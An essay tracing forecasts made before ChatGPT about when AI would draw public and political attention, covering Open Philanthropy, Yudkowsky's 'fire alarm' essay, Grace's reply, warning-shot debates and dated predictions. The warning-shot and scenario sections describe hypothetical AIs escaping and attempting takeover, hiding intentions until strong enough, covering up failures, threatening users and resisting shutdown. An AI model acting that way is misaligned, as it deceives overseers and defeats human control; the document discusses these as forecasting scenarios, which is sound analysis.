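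The foundation's expectation that demands for action would become more frequent is the clearest forecast of political attention to AI in its documents up to that point. Unlike Karnofsky's sentence of 2016, it made attention depend on continued fast progress rather than on transformative AI being close. It was also easy to get right, because it gave no number or year and the trend had already started. Muehlhauser told Inside Philanthropy in March 2019 that the foundation had noticed a lot of demand in Washington for AI policy advice over the previous couple of years. Congress had set up a National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and Matheny was a member. All of this attention came from elites, much of it from people who worked on security, and the foundation made no prediction about the wider public.

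Open Philanthropy still feared premature regulation, and it listed among the risks of the grant that CSET could bring this on by drawing attention to AI. It went ahead because it believed CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully. It also admitted that it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice. It gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing its total support to almost $102 million.

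### People before plans

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, gave the fullest argument for spending money this way. In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that research is useful if, by the time someone makes an important decision about AI, it has produced something that helps them decide well. That person might be a general, a chief executive, a diplomat, an activist or a head of state.

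Dafoe thought only about a fifth of the value of research on AI governance came from its results. The other 80% or so came from its effects on people. Researchers learn the subject, gain credibility, meet each other and train younger colleagues, some of whom later move into useful jobs. He put the share from results higher for technical work on AI safety, but still under half.

The 80% is Dafoe's personal estimate, which he supported mainly with a historical case. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and this helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others see early that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried to agree on international control in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on things nobody could have known in 1913, such as Soviet espionage, the politics of Eastern Europe, and the characters of Truman and Stalin. A blueprint drawn up decades earlier would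 have been useless, but experts who could adapt to the situation and had the decision-makers' trust could still help. Dafoe therefore wanted the field to build its competence and credibility and be ready to write a plan "when the time comes".

The case only partly supports him. Scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer had access to the people in power and helped produce the most serious plan for international control, but the negotiations still failed. Having well-informed people in place may be necessary but far from enough.

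Dafoe did not say when the time would come, and his approach seems designed to work without a date. But he acknowledged in a footnote that finished research becomes more valuable as a problem becomes urgent and needs a written solution. This implies that the field should at some point shift from training people to drafting rules, and that somebody has to judge when. If politicians suddenly wanted AI legislation, a field that had followed the 80% figure closely might have many promising junior researchers but few draft bills to offer.

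### Beyond the planning horizon

Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, published in December 2020, opens with a success from another field. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on what might happen to its more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for the people who wrote the main report to meet Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later recalled the report's "astounding effect" on him and his colleagues. The senators introduced a bill that year, which one of the report's writers had helped draft. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

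Muehlhauser used the story only to show how much good technology policy can do. It also matches the foundation's theory of political opportunity, because the crisis came from outside and experts had a proposal ready. But Carnegie and MacArthur were responding to a collapse that anyone could see on television, while Open Philanthropy was trying to prepare before any such event.

Muehlhauser then explained why the foundation found it hard to choose political goals. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might increase them by helping countries with lower safety standards get ahead. He called this doubt about whether reaching a goal would be good or bad "sign uncertainty".

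In his example of a grant without this problem, $1 million has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If we extend his example by adding a 30% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 40 − 30 = 10 units, and each unit costs $100,000. Doubts of this kind often deterred the foundation.

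Muehlhauser also remarked that relatively few people working on AI governance shared the foundation's focus on transformative AI. He thought this was understandable, since the issues were speculative and "beyond the planning horizon of most actors". He was describing 2020, but his explanation suggests a forecast. If most actors plan four years ahead, for example, they should start to think about transformative AI about four years before they expect it. Their interest would then depend on when they believe it will arrive, and an impressive product could change that belief suddenly. This reasoning applies only to transformative AI. Officials could take a strong interest in chips, surveillance or lost jobs in the meantime, and Muehlhauser's own list of useful work included a seminar series on AI for congressional staff.

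### AI crunch time

In July 2021 Muehlhauser gave his personal views to readers who already knew about longtermism, the idea that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority. He suggested that they prepare for "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that most affect the outcome of transformative AI. If such a period came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last between two and 15 years.

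He said he wouldn't argue for these guesses. He gave no probability that crunch time would come before 2100 and didn't say how likely "most likely" was, so nobody can score the forecast precisely.

A forecast of crunch time is also different from a forecast of public attention. Muehlhauser expected many of the key decisions to come from technology and national security policymakers in the United States, China and a few other places, from technology firms with very large computing resources, and perhaps from a few semiconductor companies. A government can restrict chip exports, or a company can decide how to protect its most powerful model, with hardly anyone outside the industry taking an interest. The public could also become alarmed about AI ten years before anyone makes a decision that matters much for transformative AI. Muehlhauser noted that many of the most important decisions might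 come before crunch time, when they would be hard to recognise.

Muehlhauser's career advice reflected his uncertainty about what to do. Veterans of the field disagreed even about whether faster AI progress made catastrophe more or less likely, and several, including him, had spent years on such questions without getting much clearer answers. So he advised people to try different kinds of work, build useful skills, and earn credibility through many years of service in governments or companies. When it became clearer which policies would help, they would be able to put them into practice. He pointed newcomers to the foundation's fellowship in US technology policy. He also suggested promoting longtermism to key audiences, but not campaigning for the general public's attention.

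The value of this advice depends a lot on when in his range crunch time begins. Someone who was 25 in 2021 would be 46 in late 2042, the middle of the range, and could by then be running an agency. If crunch time began in 2025, the same person would be 29 and would perhaps have completed a fellowship and held one or two junior jobs. To prepare for an early crunch time, the foundation would have needed to back people who were already senior, as it had with Matheny.

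Muehlhauser also gave a simpler reason for the foundation's low spending on AI governance. He estimated that only a few thousand people worldwide were primarily longtermists, and that far fewer had the skills and interest to work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good grants since about 2015, so it might not have been able to spend much faster even if it had confidently forecast that politicians were about to take up AI.

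## 2016 to 2022: which events were expected to draw attention

Open Philanthropy trained people for a political opportunity without naming the event that would create it. Others in its circle did discuss specific events, but mostly to work out what could convince sceptics that advanced AI was dangerous. Convincing sceptics is harder than getting AI onto the front pages, and their arguments often moved between the two without distinguishing them.

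### No fire alarm

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* announced a long essay by Yudkowsky, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded 10% of the time.

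Yudkowsky attributed this to embarrassment. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. Because they all do this, everyone sees a room full of calm people.

Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm was weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but that it gets people out of the building because it creates common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else hears it too, so nobody loses face by leaving.

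He thought that people who called it too early to work on AI safety were implicitly waiting for a similar signal that AGI was near. He argued that the signal would never come. According to him, leading scientists had already published articles explaining what would convince them that AGI was imminent, and he found three criteria in them:

- They can personally see how to build AGI with their current tools.
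- Their own work no longer gives them a sense that everything is difficult.
- An AI impresses them with how smart it is in ways that still feel magical to them, such as in conversation.

He thought all three would come too late to be useful. He argued that a scientist who can see how to build AGI is practically there already, and that work at the frontier always feels difficult because companies don't pay large salaries for what a graduate student could do in a week. He equated the third criterion with the AI "actually being an AGI already". He didn't name the scientists, so the list is an opponent's summary of their views.

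He also gave examples of experts who failed to foresee their own breakthroughs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. These examples show that the people closest to a technology can fail to foresee it, though two cases don't show how often that happens.

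Milestones wouldn't settle the matter either. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learned that a computer could play chess well without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky was more impressed by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because its methods were more general. But people could still argue that Go had turned out to be easier than expected.

His prediction was narrower than the title suggests. He ruled out an unmistakable sign, before AGI exists, that everyone would accept as proof that AGI is close and that would make it socially acceptable to act. He didn't rule out media coverage, congressional hearings or public fear. He allowed for a general panic, but expected it to be "set off by a Hollywood movie" and to focus on fairly trivial dangers. He also thought there might be more developments like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Musk's tweets about it,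 and the computer scientist Stuart Russell openly joining those who were worried.

So politicians could spend a whole year on AI without contradicting the essay, as long as experts still disagreed about how close AGI was. Some experts will almost always disagree, so the prediction is very hard to disprove. It is also little help to someone planning a political campaign, because legislators regularly act on problems that experts are still arguing about.

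Yudkowsky had a separate reason to expect little from politics, which he called the "law of continued failure". He argued that a country incompetent enough to protect bank accounts with a nine-digit number won't fix this after a hundred million of those numbers leak, because a country able to respond well to the leak would have chosen a better system in the first place. By the same reasoning, a warning about AI might get a lot of attention without leading to sensible action.

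### Grace's reply

Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. Yudkowsky had used one of its surveys to argue that experts weren't really forecasting. Respondents asked about occupations gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every one within 121 years, while those asked about tasks gave the same chance within 44 years.

Grace (2021) agreed "forcefully" with about half of the essay but thought it was wrong about alarms. She argued that people respond to most dangers, including fires, without a single moment of common knowledge. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was also ringing, and the participants who sat with actors still stayed in the room. She suspected that real alarms mostly help by alerting people who haven't seen the fire, such as those who are asleep. In schools and dormitories, they also work because an authority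 has decided that everyone must leave.

She described a "ratcheting" of concern in place of the alarm. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees that it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it, and the process speeds up when people have evidence to point to. Saying "have you seen GPT-3 though?" (OpenAI's 2020 language model) is easier than saying that AI seems scary, because the speaker doesn't have to rely on their own judgement.

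Grace found several dangers that people had acted on without an obvious alarm. A few scientists worried about experiments with recombinant DNA, and their concern grew and led to the Asilomar conference, despite opposition from other scientists. For ozone depletion, the closest thing to an alarm was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which seems to have prompted several countries to ban the chemicals responsible. But a smaller group was already worried before then, and their work presumably led to the report.

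She also thought a change in the social situation was more likely than a technical development to create common knowledge, since any technical development will worry some people and not others. For example, she considered Stephen Hawking saying that AI is a problem to be more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because he had taken responsibility for judging the danger and others could cite him. She didn't predict how many such people it would take, or when they would speak.

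Grace's most political idea was that a fear can spread by becoming associated with one group, whose members then win approval for expressing it and can ignore mockery from the other group. She thought this had happened with climate change and covid-19, and that it might be the normal way for concern to spread in a large society. If so, AI could become a prominent political issue while half the public dismissed the danger. This would not meet Yudkowsky's definition of an alarm, and most people would not consider it a good response.

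In a comment on the LessWrong version of Grace's reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, a reader objected that she had mostly supported Yudkowsky. If fire alarms are rare, most dangers have nothing that creates common knowledge, which is bad news. The remaining disagreement is about speed. Gradual concern may be enough for a danger that grows over thirty years but useless against one that grows over two years. Grace conceded that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" and didn't estimate how long it takes.

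### Warning shots

A warning shot is a limited AI failure or near miss that shows people a larger danger in time for them to act. In March 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), who wrote about AI forecasting, asked on LessWrong: *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* To count, an event had to change the minds of more than half of the government officials, AI researchers and other relevant people who were then sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. In his example, an AI about as smart as a very smart politician escapes and tries to take over the world, but only gets as far as North Korea before people stop it.

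Kokotajlo thought such scenarios were unlikely. The AI would have to be capable enough to do frightening damage but not capable enough to succeed, and he believed that range was very narrow. He also thought an AI in that range would probably realise it and wait until it was stronger. The most plausible exception he could think of was an AI with little to gain from waiting, which might gamble on a 1% chance of success. He put the chance of something like that happening at about 5%.

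Other people suggested AIs that would defeat themselves. One might destroy a data centre without understanding that it was running there. The person who proposed this kind of AI put the chance of a warning shot from it at 2% to 10%. Another AI, built to care only about the next hour and told to damage its own computer case, might hack a nuclear weapon and aim it at itself. Another person pointed out that a very well-written book could have the same effect as a disaster.

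The most substantial reply disagreed that the bar was high. Its writer expected many AI systems to fail in ways that looked malicious and then cover it up. AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten their users, and AI soldiers would desert. The writer also expected occasional high-profile disasters, and thought most people would see that there was a serious problem. On this view the range doesn't look narrow, because an AI can kill or frighten many people while being far from able to take over a country. Christiano had made a similar prediction in 2013, that easier problems with AI would arrive before harder ones.

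Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He agreed that a series of smaller events could be as good as one big one, and was much more likely. For example, if each incident convinced 5% of the remaining sceptics, fourteen incidents would convince just over half, since 1 − 0.95^14 is about 51%. But this only works if people remember the earlier incidents and see them as examples of the same problem, and someone who hears that an AI has embezzled money may see only a need for better accounting software.

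Gradual failures may also stop providing warning when it is most needed. According to the same reply, developers might eliminate the visible failures one by one and be left with only the AIs patient enough to hide their intentions. In a related debate, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, expected no warning shot by default if AIs learned to deceive people. Even without a sudden jump in ability, an AI could become good at lying, and at judging its own chances, before it was strong enough to win, and it would then have good reason to behave well until it was. Others countered that people deceive each other all the time and often get caught, so everyone knows deception happens, and that early AI liars might be just as clumsy.

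Later writers raised two more practical doubts. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* points out that if AI helped someone cause a pandemic, people might never trace it back to AI. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study that asked sceptics how they would react to a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. They said their estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.10% to 0.25%. This suggests that disasters may do little to convert sceptics, but a government could still respond forcefully to such a disaster while considering human extinction very unlikely.

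Nearly everyone in the 2020 discussion was asking about belief in existential risk. Kokotajlo thought minor failures, such as embezzlement by AI employees, were too weak to convert sceptics, but they could easily lead to hearings and new laws. His probabilities are therefore too low if read as forecasts of political salience. *Preparing for a warning shot* later said that the early assumption of no meaningful warning shots looked weaker than it once had.

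### Would people sleepwalk into disaster?

In 2016 Stefan Schubert, who also wrote on LessWrong, had already questioned the pessimism behind many of these arguments. He argued that forecasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a bad outcome, an error he called "sleepwalk bias". Marx, for instance, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution. Others predicted that the world would run out of resources, or that computers would fail on January 1, 2000. Schubert thought that most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people hadn't acted with determination and ingenuity.

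He suggested two causes. Extending a current trend into the future is easier than working out how millions of people will react to it, and people often confuse predictions with warnings. Someone who says "this will end in disaster" may mean that it will if nobody acts, but listeners, and sometimes the speaker, take it as a forecast.

Schubert presented the bias as one reason among others to be somewhat less pessimistic, and accepted that stronger reasons might point the other way. He didn't claim that disasters never happen or want people to reduce their efforts. He added that people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if they can't see it in time, or if they see it but can't do anything about it.

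Schubert's critics replied with disasters that had happened despite warnings, such as the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. One also noted that a fair test would need a representative sample of predictions and warnings, which nobody had. The same complaint applies to Schubert's examples, because he chose cases that turned out well. His main point is still useful for forecasting politics. A scenario in which AI improves dramatically for years and voters and officials never react contains a strong prediction about human behaviour, which needs to be defended like any other.

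### Two lessons from covid-19

Pessimists and optimists both cited the covid-19 pandemic, which looked like a natural test of how people respond to warnings. In Kokotajlo's discussion, which began as the first wave was spreading, the commenter who wrote the long reply predicted that the pandemic would probably not convince half of the sceptics that a pandemic could threaten human survival. He added that warning shots from AI might not be much more convincing. Kokotajlo thought it was too early to say. If the virus killed millions, he expected most people to notice how badly their societies had performed and to support more funding for preparedness.

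Yudkowsky later cited the pandemic as evidence for the pessimists' view. In a remark quoted under *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, he called it a "pretty gloomy fact" that after such a disaster about half of the United States no longer wanted to take vaccines. (He also called the virus synthetic, although its origin remains unresolved.) Other pessimists pointed out that governments still hadn't banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them.

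Optimists were more impressed by how strongly governments and ordinary people had reacted once the danger was close. One called this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, Latin for roughly "we who are about to die don't want to". Schubert agreed that people often underestimate how much policy and behaviour change in response to a disaster, and linked this to his idea of "sleepwalk bias".

The optimists were talking about how people responded during the pandemic, and the pessimists about what people did to prevent the next one. A country can close its schools within days and then lose interest in preparedness two years later. The optimists' lesson applies if AI causes harm slowly and visibly. But if the first really serious failure can't be undone, people have to act on smaller failures beforehand, and the pessimists' lesson matters more.

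Grace thought covid-19 showed that a danger can dominate public life without people agreeing on how alarmed to be. She described concern that came in waves and differed hugely between individuals, with many people judging each other for being too careful or too careless. As a forecast of how politics might treat AI, this is more specific than predicting only whether people will react.

### Oil spills and AI accidents

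In *The next decades might be wild* (2022), the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn described how the world might look if the median date for transformative AI were around 2036. It is one of the most detailed accounts of a public that fails to react. Hobbhahn had low confidence in the exact story and wrote it partly to find out what such a timeline would feel like.

In his 2030s, hackers publish a drug company's AI model, and unknown people use it to design a pathogen. They release it at an airport in Dubai, killing about 1,000 people. Governments pass no major legislation, and a week later everyone has forgotten the attack. In other incidents, a chatbot tries to found a cult that will free it, and a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster and resists attempts to shut it off. The public forgets these events as quickly as "an oil spill in the 2010s or a crypto scam in 2022".

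Hobbhahn expected a good deal of public concern about AI and some elite attention, but very little effective policy. In the 2020s of his story, a distorted version of AI safety becomes part of the culture wars, while long-term risks rarely reach legislators because their constituents don't care about them. In the 2030s the public demands regulation, as it did with banks after 2008, and governments pass laws that achieve almost nothing.

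Schubert replied that these incidents would alarm people much more than an oil spill would. People understand oil spills, and one spill doesn't make them expect ever larger ones. In Hobbhahn's story, the harm comes from a new and poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year, so each incident gives people reason to expect worse ones. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant fits this argument, because it frightened people across the United States even though it caused no immediate deaths. Schubert also thought Hobbhahn had overrated economic incentives and underrated governments, and he wasn't convinced that governments would respond in as misdirected a way as Hobbhahn described.

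Schubert seems right about the comparison. People judge an accident partly by what it suggests will happen next, yet Hobbhahn imagined them learning almost nothing from a long series of increasingly strange accidents. But Schubert's argument about how worried people would be doesn't show that they would stay worried, or that they would rank AI above the cost of living when they voted.

This exchange is limited evidence of what people expected before ChatGPT, because Hobbhahn published his post on December 15, 2022, about two weeks after the chatbot came out, and Schubert replied later. Hobbhahn mentioned that he had written his passage on cryptocurrency before the exchange FTX collapsed in November, so part of the text is older than ChatGPT. The line about oil spills may not be, as its "crypto scam in 2022" could refer to FTX. By early April 2023, Hobbhahn thought his timelines were too long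 and expected many of the events he had placed in the 2030s to happen before 2030.

### Consumer products

None of these writers named a popular consumer product as the event that would make AI a political issue. The closest suggestion was the arrival of talking home robots, one of two possible fire alarms listed by a reader of Yudkowsky's essay. The reader expected the robots to unsettle people by seeming almost human, rather than to draw attention by being useful and popular. The reader's other fire alarm was an "AI Chernobyl", such as a computer virus attacking a nuclear power station.

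Several writers did expect the products themselves. In *What 2026 looks like*, a scenario from 2021, Kokotajlo imagined apps that would compare prices and buy a USB stick for their users, or build them a personal website. In his 2022 the apps weren't very useful yet, but part of their promise was that a working app would produce data for training better models. He didn't connect this with any reaction from politicians. Hobbhahn predicted that by the end of the 2020s personal assistants would be as normal as Google was in 2022, but in his story this mostly brings their makers high valuations and good political connections.

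In his third criterion, Yudkowsky treated an AI that seemed smart in conversation as practically the same thing as AGI. His essay therefore had no category for a machine that talks well enough to impress almost everyone but still falls well short of AGI. After ChatGPT appeared, a reader asked in the essay's comments whether ChatGPT already counted as AGI, since it seemed pretty smart in conversation.

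These writers were looking for evidence that would convince a sceptic of catastrophic danger. A helpful chatbot is weak evidence of that, and using one every day might even make AI seem harmless. But legislators don't need to believe in catastrophe to take an interest in something that constituents, journalists and their own children have all started using. A popular product can also create common knowledge, which Yudkowsky considered essential to a fire alarm, because its users know that everyone else has seen it too. They can all know that AI has become capable without agreeing that it is dangerous.

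## 2018 to 2022: dated forecasts of public attention

The people who argued about fire alarms and warning shots rarely said when they expected one. A few forecasts made before ChatGPT do give a date or probability for public attention to AI, usually in passing, in longer pieces about technology.

### Five years without much change

Slate Star Codex's *Five More Years* has the clearest of these forecasts. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was popular with people who worked on AI risk, marked the blog's fifth anniversary in February 2018 with predictions for the next five years. He wrote that AI safety concerns would occupy "about the same percent of the public imagination as today", and set February 15, 2023 as the date for grading all the predictions.

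Alexander also forecast how widely accepted AI risk would feel as a field by then, giving a 50% chance to more than in 2018, 40% to about the same and 10% to less. Acceptance could grow while public attention stayed flat, because researchers and donors can come to accept a field that most people haven't heard of. Alexander didn't say whose acceptance he meant or how he would measure the public imagination, so only he could grade either forecast.

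The rest of Alexander's paragraph on AI helps explain why he expected so little change. He predicted that AI would achieve spectacular things but that people would dismiss each of them, calling a win at a complicated game a parlour trick, excellent translation brute force, and pictures or stories made to order nothing like real art. He also expected no sudden replacement of truck drivers before 2023, and no obvious large-scale unemployment from technology. He thought AI would keep improving but that the public would think about its dangers no more than before, which makes him one of the few people before ChatGPT who forecast attention separately from capability.

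He did, however, expect even a small scare to provoke a massive, panicky response if somebody did something stupid or awful with a pathogen. He made no such trigger forecast for AI, and none of his 15 numbered predictions about US politics mentioned it.

Alexander graded the list in February 2023 on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten (2023), and gave the AI section an A. He judged that AI risk had become more widely accepted. He added a "small quibble" that safety concerns might now take up a very slightly larger share of the public imagination. He wrote this less than three months after ChatGPT came out and a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. Public discussion of AI risk grew rapidly that spring, so he would probably have earned a lower grade if the deadline had been a few months later.

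Even without that accident of timing, the A would be weak evidence that he understood what drives attention. In the earlier illustration, a trigger had a 5% chance of happening each year. A forecast of "no change over five years" would then come true about 77% of the time (0.95^5), compared with 100% of the time if attention never arrives. Five quiet years are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely in the second case as in the first.

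Alexander similarly wondered whether some of his successful predictions, which took the form "things won't change", were like "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller", a strategy that usually earns a little and occasionally loses everything. In one example from the same list, he had given a 1% chance in 2018 that *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be substantially overturned by 2023. The Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. He had expected such a change to take more than five years even if he was wrong about everything else. He later thought he should have said 5% to 10%.

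By then he thought AI politics deserved its own forecasts. He published predictions for 2028 with the grades, including one that compares AI with abortion as a political issue.

### A second opinion

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, answered most of Alexander's list soon after it appeared. He discussed several of Alexander's remarks about AI, but not the one about the public imagination. He gave a 60% chance that AI risk would feel more widely accepted, a 30% chance that it would feel the same, and a 10% chance that it would feel less accepted.

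A Brier score gives a rough comparison. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast probability of each of the three outcomes and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others), so lower is better. If "more" is the right answer, Alexander scores 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42 and McCluskey scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. Giving each outcome one third would score 0.67. Both did better than chance, and McCluskey did somewhat better than Alexander, but this is only one question, and Alexander decided the answer by feel.

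McCluskey disagreed more sharply about jobs. He gave a 60% chance that self-driving trucks would replace at least 5% of US truck drivers by 2023, while Alexander gave 10%. He also gave a 70% chance of a recession that pushed US unemployment above 6%, and predicted that roughly half of the people who commented on its causes would blame technology. This is a forecast of public debate about automation, in which rising unemployment, whatever its cause, leads people to look for something to blame. Unemployment did pass 6% in 2020, but the pandemic was an obvious cause.

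### The politics of *What 2026 looks like*

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* on August 6, 2021, for a workshop on writing detailed stories about the future. He wrote an account of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued in this way to 2026. Most of the essay is about technology, but it also has a fairly full political plot:

- **2023.** The hype is "insane". Everyone is talking about whether the new systems have common sense, and bitter opinion pieces argue that they don't.
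- **2024.** The hype begins to fade. Russia, political campaigns and others use AI to produce propaganda, and a growing bipartisan movement worries about this and about censorship. The United States and China fight over chips with tariffs and export controls.
- **2025.** Researchers find that some AIs will press a "kill all humans" button in certain situations. The press covers it eagerly, but hardly anyone is shocked, because other researchers can get the same AIs to refuse.
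- **2026.** Various countries have rules against AI propaganda, but the rules are patchy and often poorly enforced. Polarisation has left the US and many other Western governments gridlocked.

Kokotajlo's forecast of hype in 2023 is probably the best-timed forecast of attention published before ChatGPT. But the hype he described was commercial, similar to the earlier enthusiasm for self-driving cars and drone delivery, and it involved no politicians.

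When politics enters the story, people worry about manipulation, while mainly the AI risk community worries that humans might lose control of AI. Kokotajlo later said in a comment on the essay that his median date for advanced AI had been about 2029, and that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of the year 2027. With that ending, the public becomes concerned about AI three years before the takeover, but about a different problem. Yudkowsky similarly expected in his 2017 essay that any panic would be about fairly trivial dangers.

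Kokotajlo used much firmer methods to forecast the technology than the politics. For example, he estimated that a training run that cost $1 billion in 2020 would cost $10 million in 2025, because better methods and cheaper hardware would each cut the cost by a factor of ten. He based the estimate on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and assumed that costs would fall about 50% faster than she expected. *What 2026 looks like* contains no comparable estimate for politics, so a reader can't tell how large the bipartisan movement is or how likely Kokotajlo thought it was.

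The technical parts also turned out better. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo year by year and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo had foreseen the steps from text predictors to chatbots to AI agents, and roughly when they would come. But he told Collier he had "basically missed" on propaganda, which had grown less than he feared. He was still very uncertain about this, because people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

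In 2021, he explained, many technology companies seemed to him to be on the left and steering public debate through their moderation decisions. He assumed that they would do more of this as AI made it easier, and that conservatives would respond by building a separate internet. Instead, the practice went out of fashion, and some of the companies switched to supporting Donald Trump. The political trend reversed within a few years, while computing costs kept falling as they had for decades.

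He also forecast that the US government would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out. The main restrictions came in October, before ChatGPT was released, so neither the chatbot nor public alarm about it caused this burst of elite attention.

### Questions on forecasting sites

On forecasting sites such as Metaculus, many users assign probabilities to the same precisely worded question, and the site scores them once the answer is known. Before November 2022, these sites had many questions about AI, but apparently none on whether it would feature in an election, whether Congress would pass a law about its risks, or how many voters would call it the country's main problem. An obscure one may have existed among the several thousand questions on Metaculus.

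The nearest match is a Metaculus question about a poll, *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed* (2022). It was open for two weeks from February 28, 2022, and 31 users estimated what percentage of US adults had agreed that "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". Their median estimate was 65.6%, and Metaculus gives the result as 69.2%.

The users were guessing the result of a survey from the previous year, not forecasting a change in opinion. But their guess shows that a small crowd could estimate public concern to within four percentage points. Public concern was already high nine months before ChatGPT, so a forecast that "most Americans will worry about AI" would have described something already true. Only a forecast about attention or priority could have been informative.

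Other questions measured academic or public attention, but not political attention to AI. Around 2021, Metaculus users were predicting how many papers on AI ethics and algorithmic bias would appear by the end of 2022. They also gave an 80% chance that the effective altruism movement's impact would be visible in 2030 on Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term. A question on searches for "AI safety" would have provided a checkable measure of Alexander's "public imagination".

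Users of Elicit, another forecasting tool, gave about a 40% chance that the share of AI research money going to alignment would rise by more than half within two years if AI researchers learned of a catastrophe caused by a deceptive AI. This trigger forecast includes a number, which Kokotajlo's discussion of warning shots mostly lacked. However, it is about how researchers and their funders would react, and it doesn't give the chance of the catastrophe itself.

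CSET, a Washington think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, came closest to having a suitable tool for making dated forecasts of public attention to AI, a forecasting site for policy questions called Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) listed public interest in automation among the trends that could shape the world in 2025, along with remote work and US-China relations. Foretell's users also forecast how much the US government would spend on grants for surveillance-related AI.

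According to CSET's *Forecasting the Election's Effect on American Opinion of China*, the forecasters expected 74% of Americans to have an unfavourable view of China in 2022 if Trump won the 2020 election, and 68% if Joe Biden did. The question specified a regular poll, a year and an event that might change the result. A similar question about AI, with a major accident in place of the election, would have been a good way to forecast salience.

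The first Metaculus questions about AI risk as a political matter seem to date from 2023, when the subject was already in the news. On March 15, the day after GPT-4 came out, Barnett (2023) opened one about a US government assessment of existential risk from AI. Metaculus' *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States?* (2023) opened on May 17. That day, users could also start predicting whether both presidential candidates would discuss AI in the 2024 debates (Metaculus' *Will AI be meaningfully discussed by both candidates* (2023)).

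### The starting level

By January 2019, there was a baseline for forecasting changes in American opinion on AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that more Americans supported developing AI than opposed it, and that an overwhelming majority thought AI and robots should be carefully managed. They also compared how people saw AI's potential harm with how they saw other global risks.

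*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Baobao Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) surveyed 2,000 Americans about 13 problems in governing AI and how far they trusted governments, companies and other bodies to develop it responsibly. Respondents considered many of these problems important.

The survey measured opinion at one moment and did not predict how it would change. Respondents were also reacting to 13 problems the researchers presented, and someone can call them all important without having thought about any of them before. The survey therefore shows that Americans were open to rules for AI well before ChatGPT, but not that they were already thinking about AI. Someone forecasting public concern could have predicted how Americans would answer the same questions in 2021 or 2023.

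### A private bet in 2022

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, says he rearranged his work because he expected a surge in public attention. In the LessWrong thread *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), he recalled that during 2022 he had come to expect "a huge flood of interest".

He gave two reasons. The first was AI progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues had created to cover dozens of academic and professional subjects. He had long thought that once AI systems scored above a certain level on it, Google would see AI as a threat to the survival of its search engine, and in 2022 it looked as if they would reach that level in 2023. The second was that many well-connected guests at a party at a rich person's house, before ChatGPT, were becoming much more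 anxious about AI.

The benchmark argument ties attention to capability differently from most forecasts in this field. Karnofsky expected people to become intensely aware of transformative AI when it was very close. Hendrycks expected attention at a much lower level of ability, when AI would endanger a large company's main business and the company's reaction would alert everyone else. He could watch the benchmark scores rise from month to month, which gave him an approximate date. The guests at the party are a more direct sign of elite attention, though they are a small and unusual sample.

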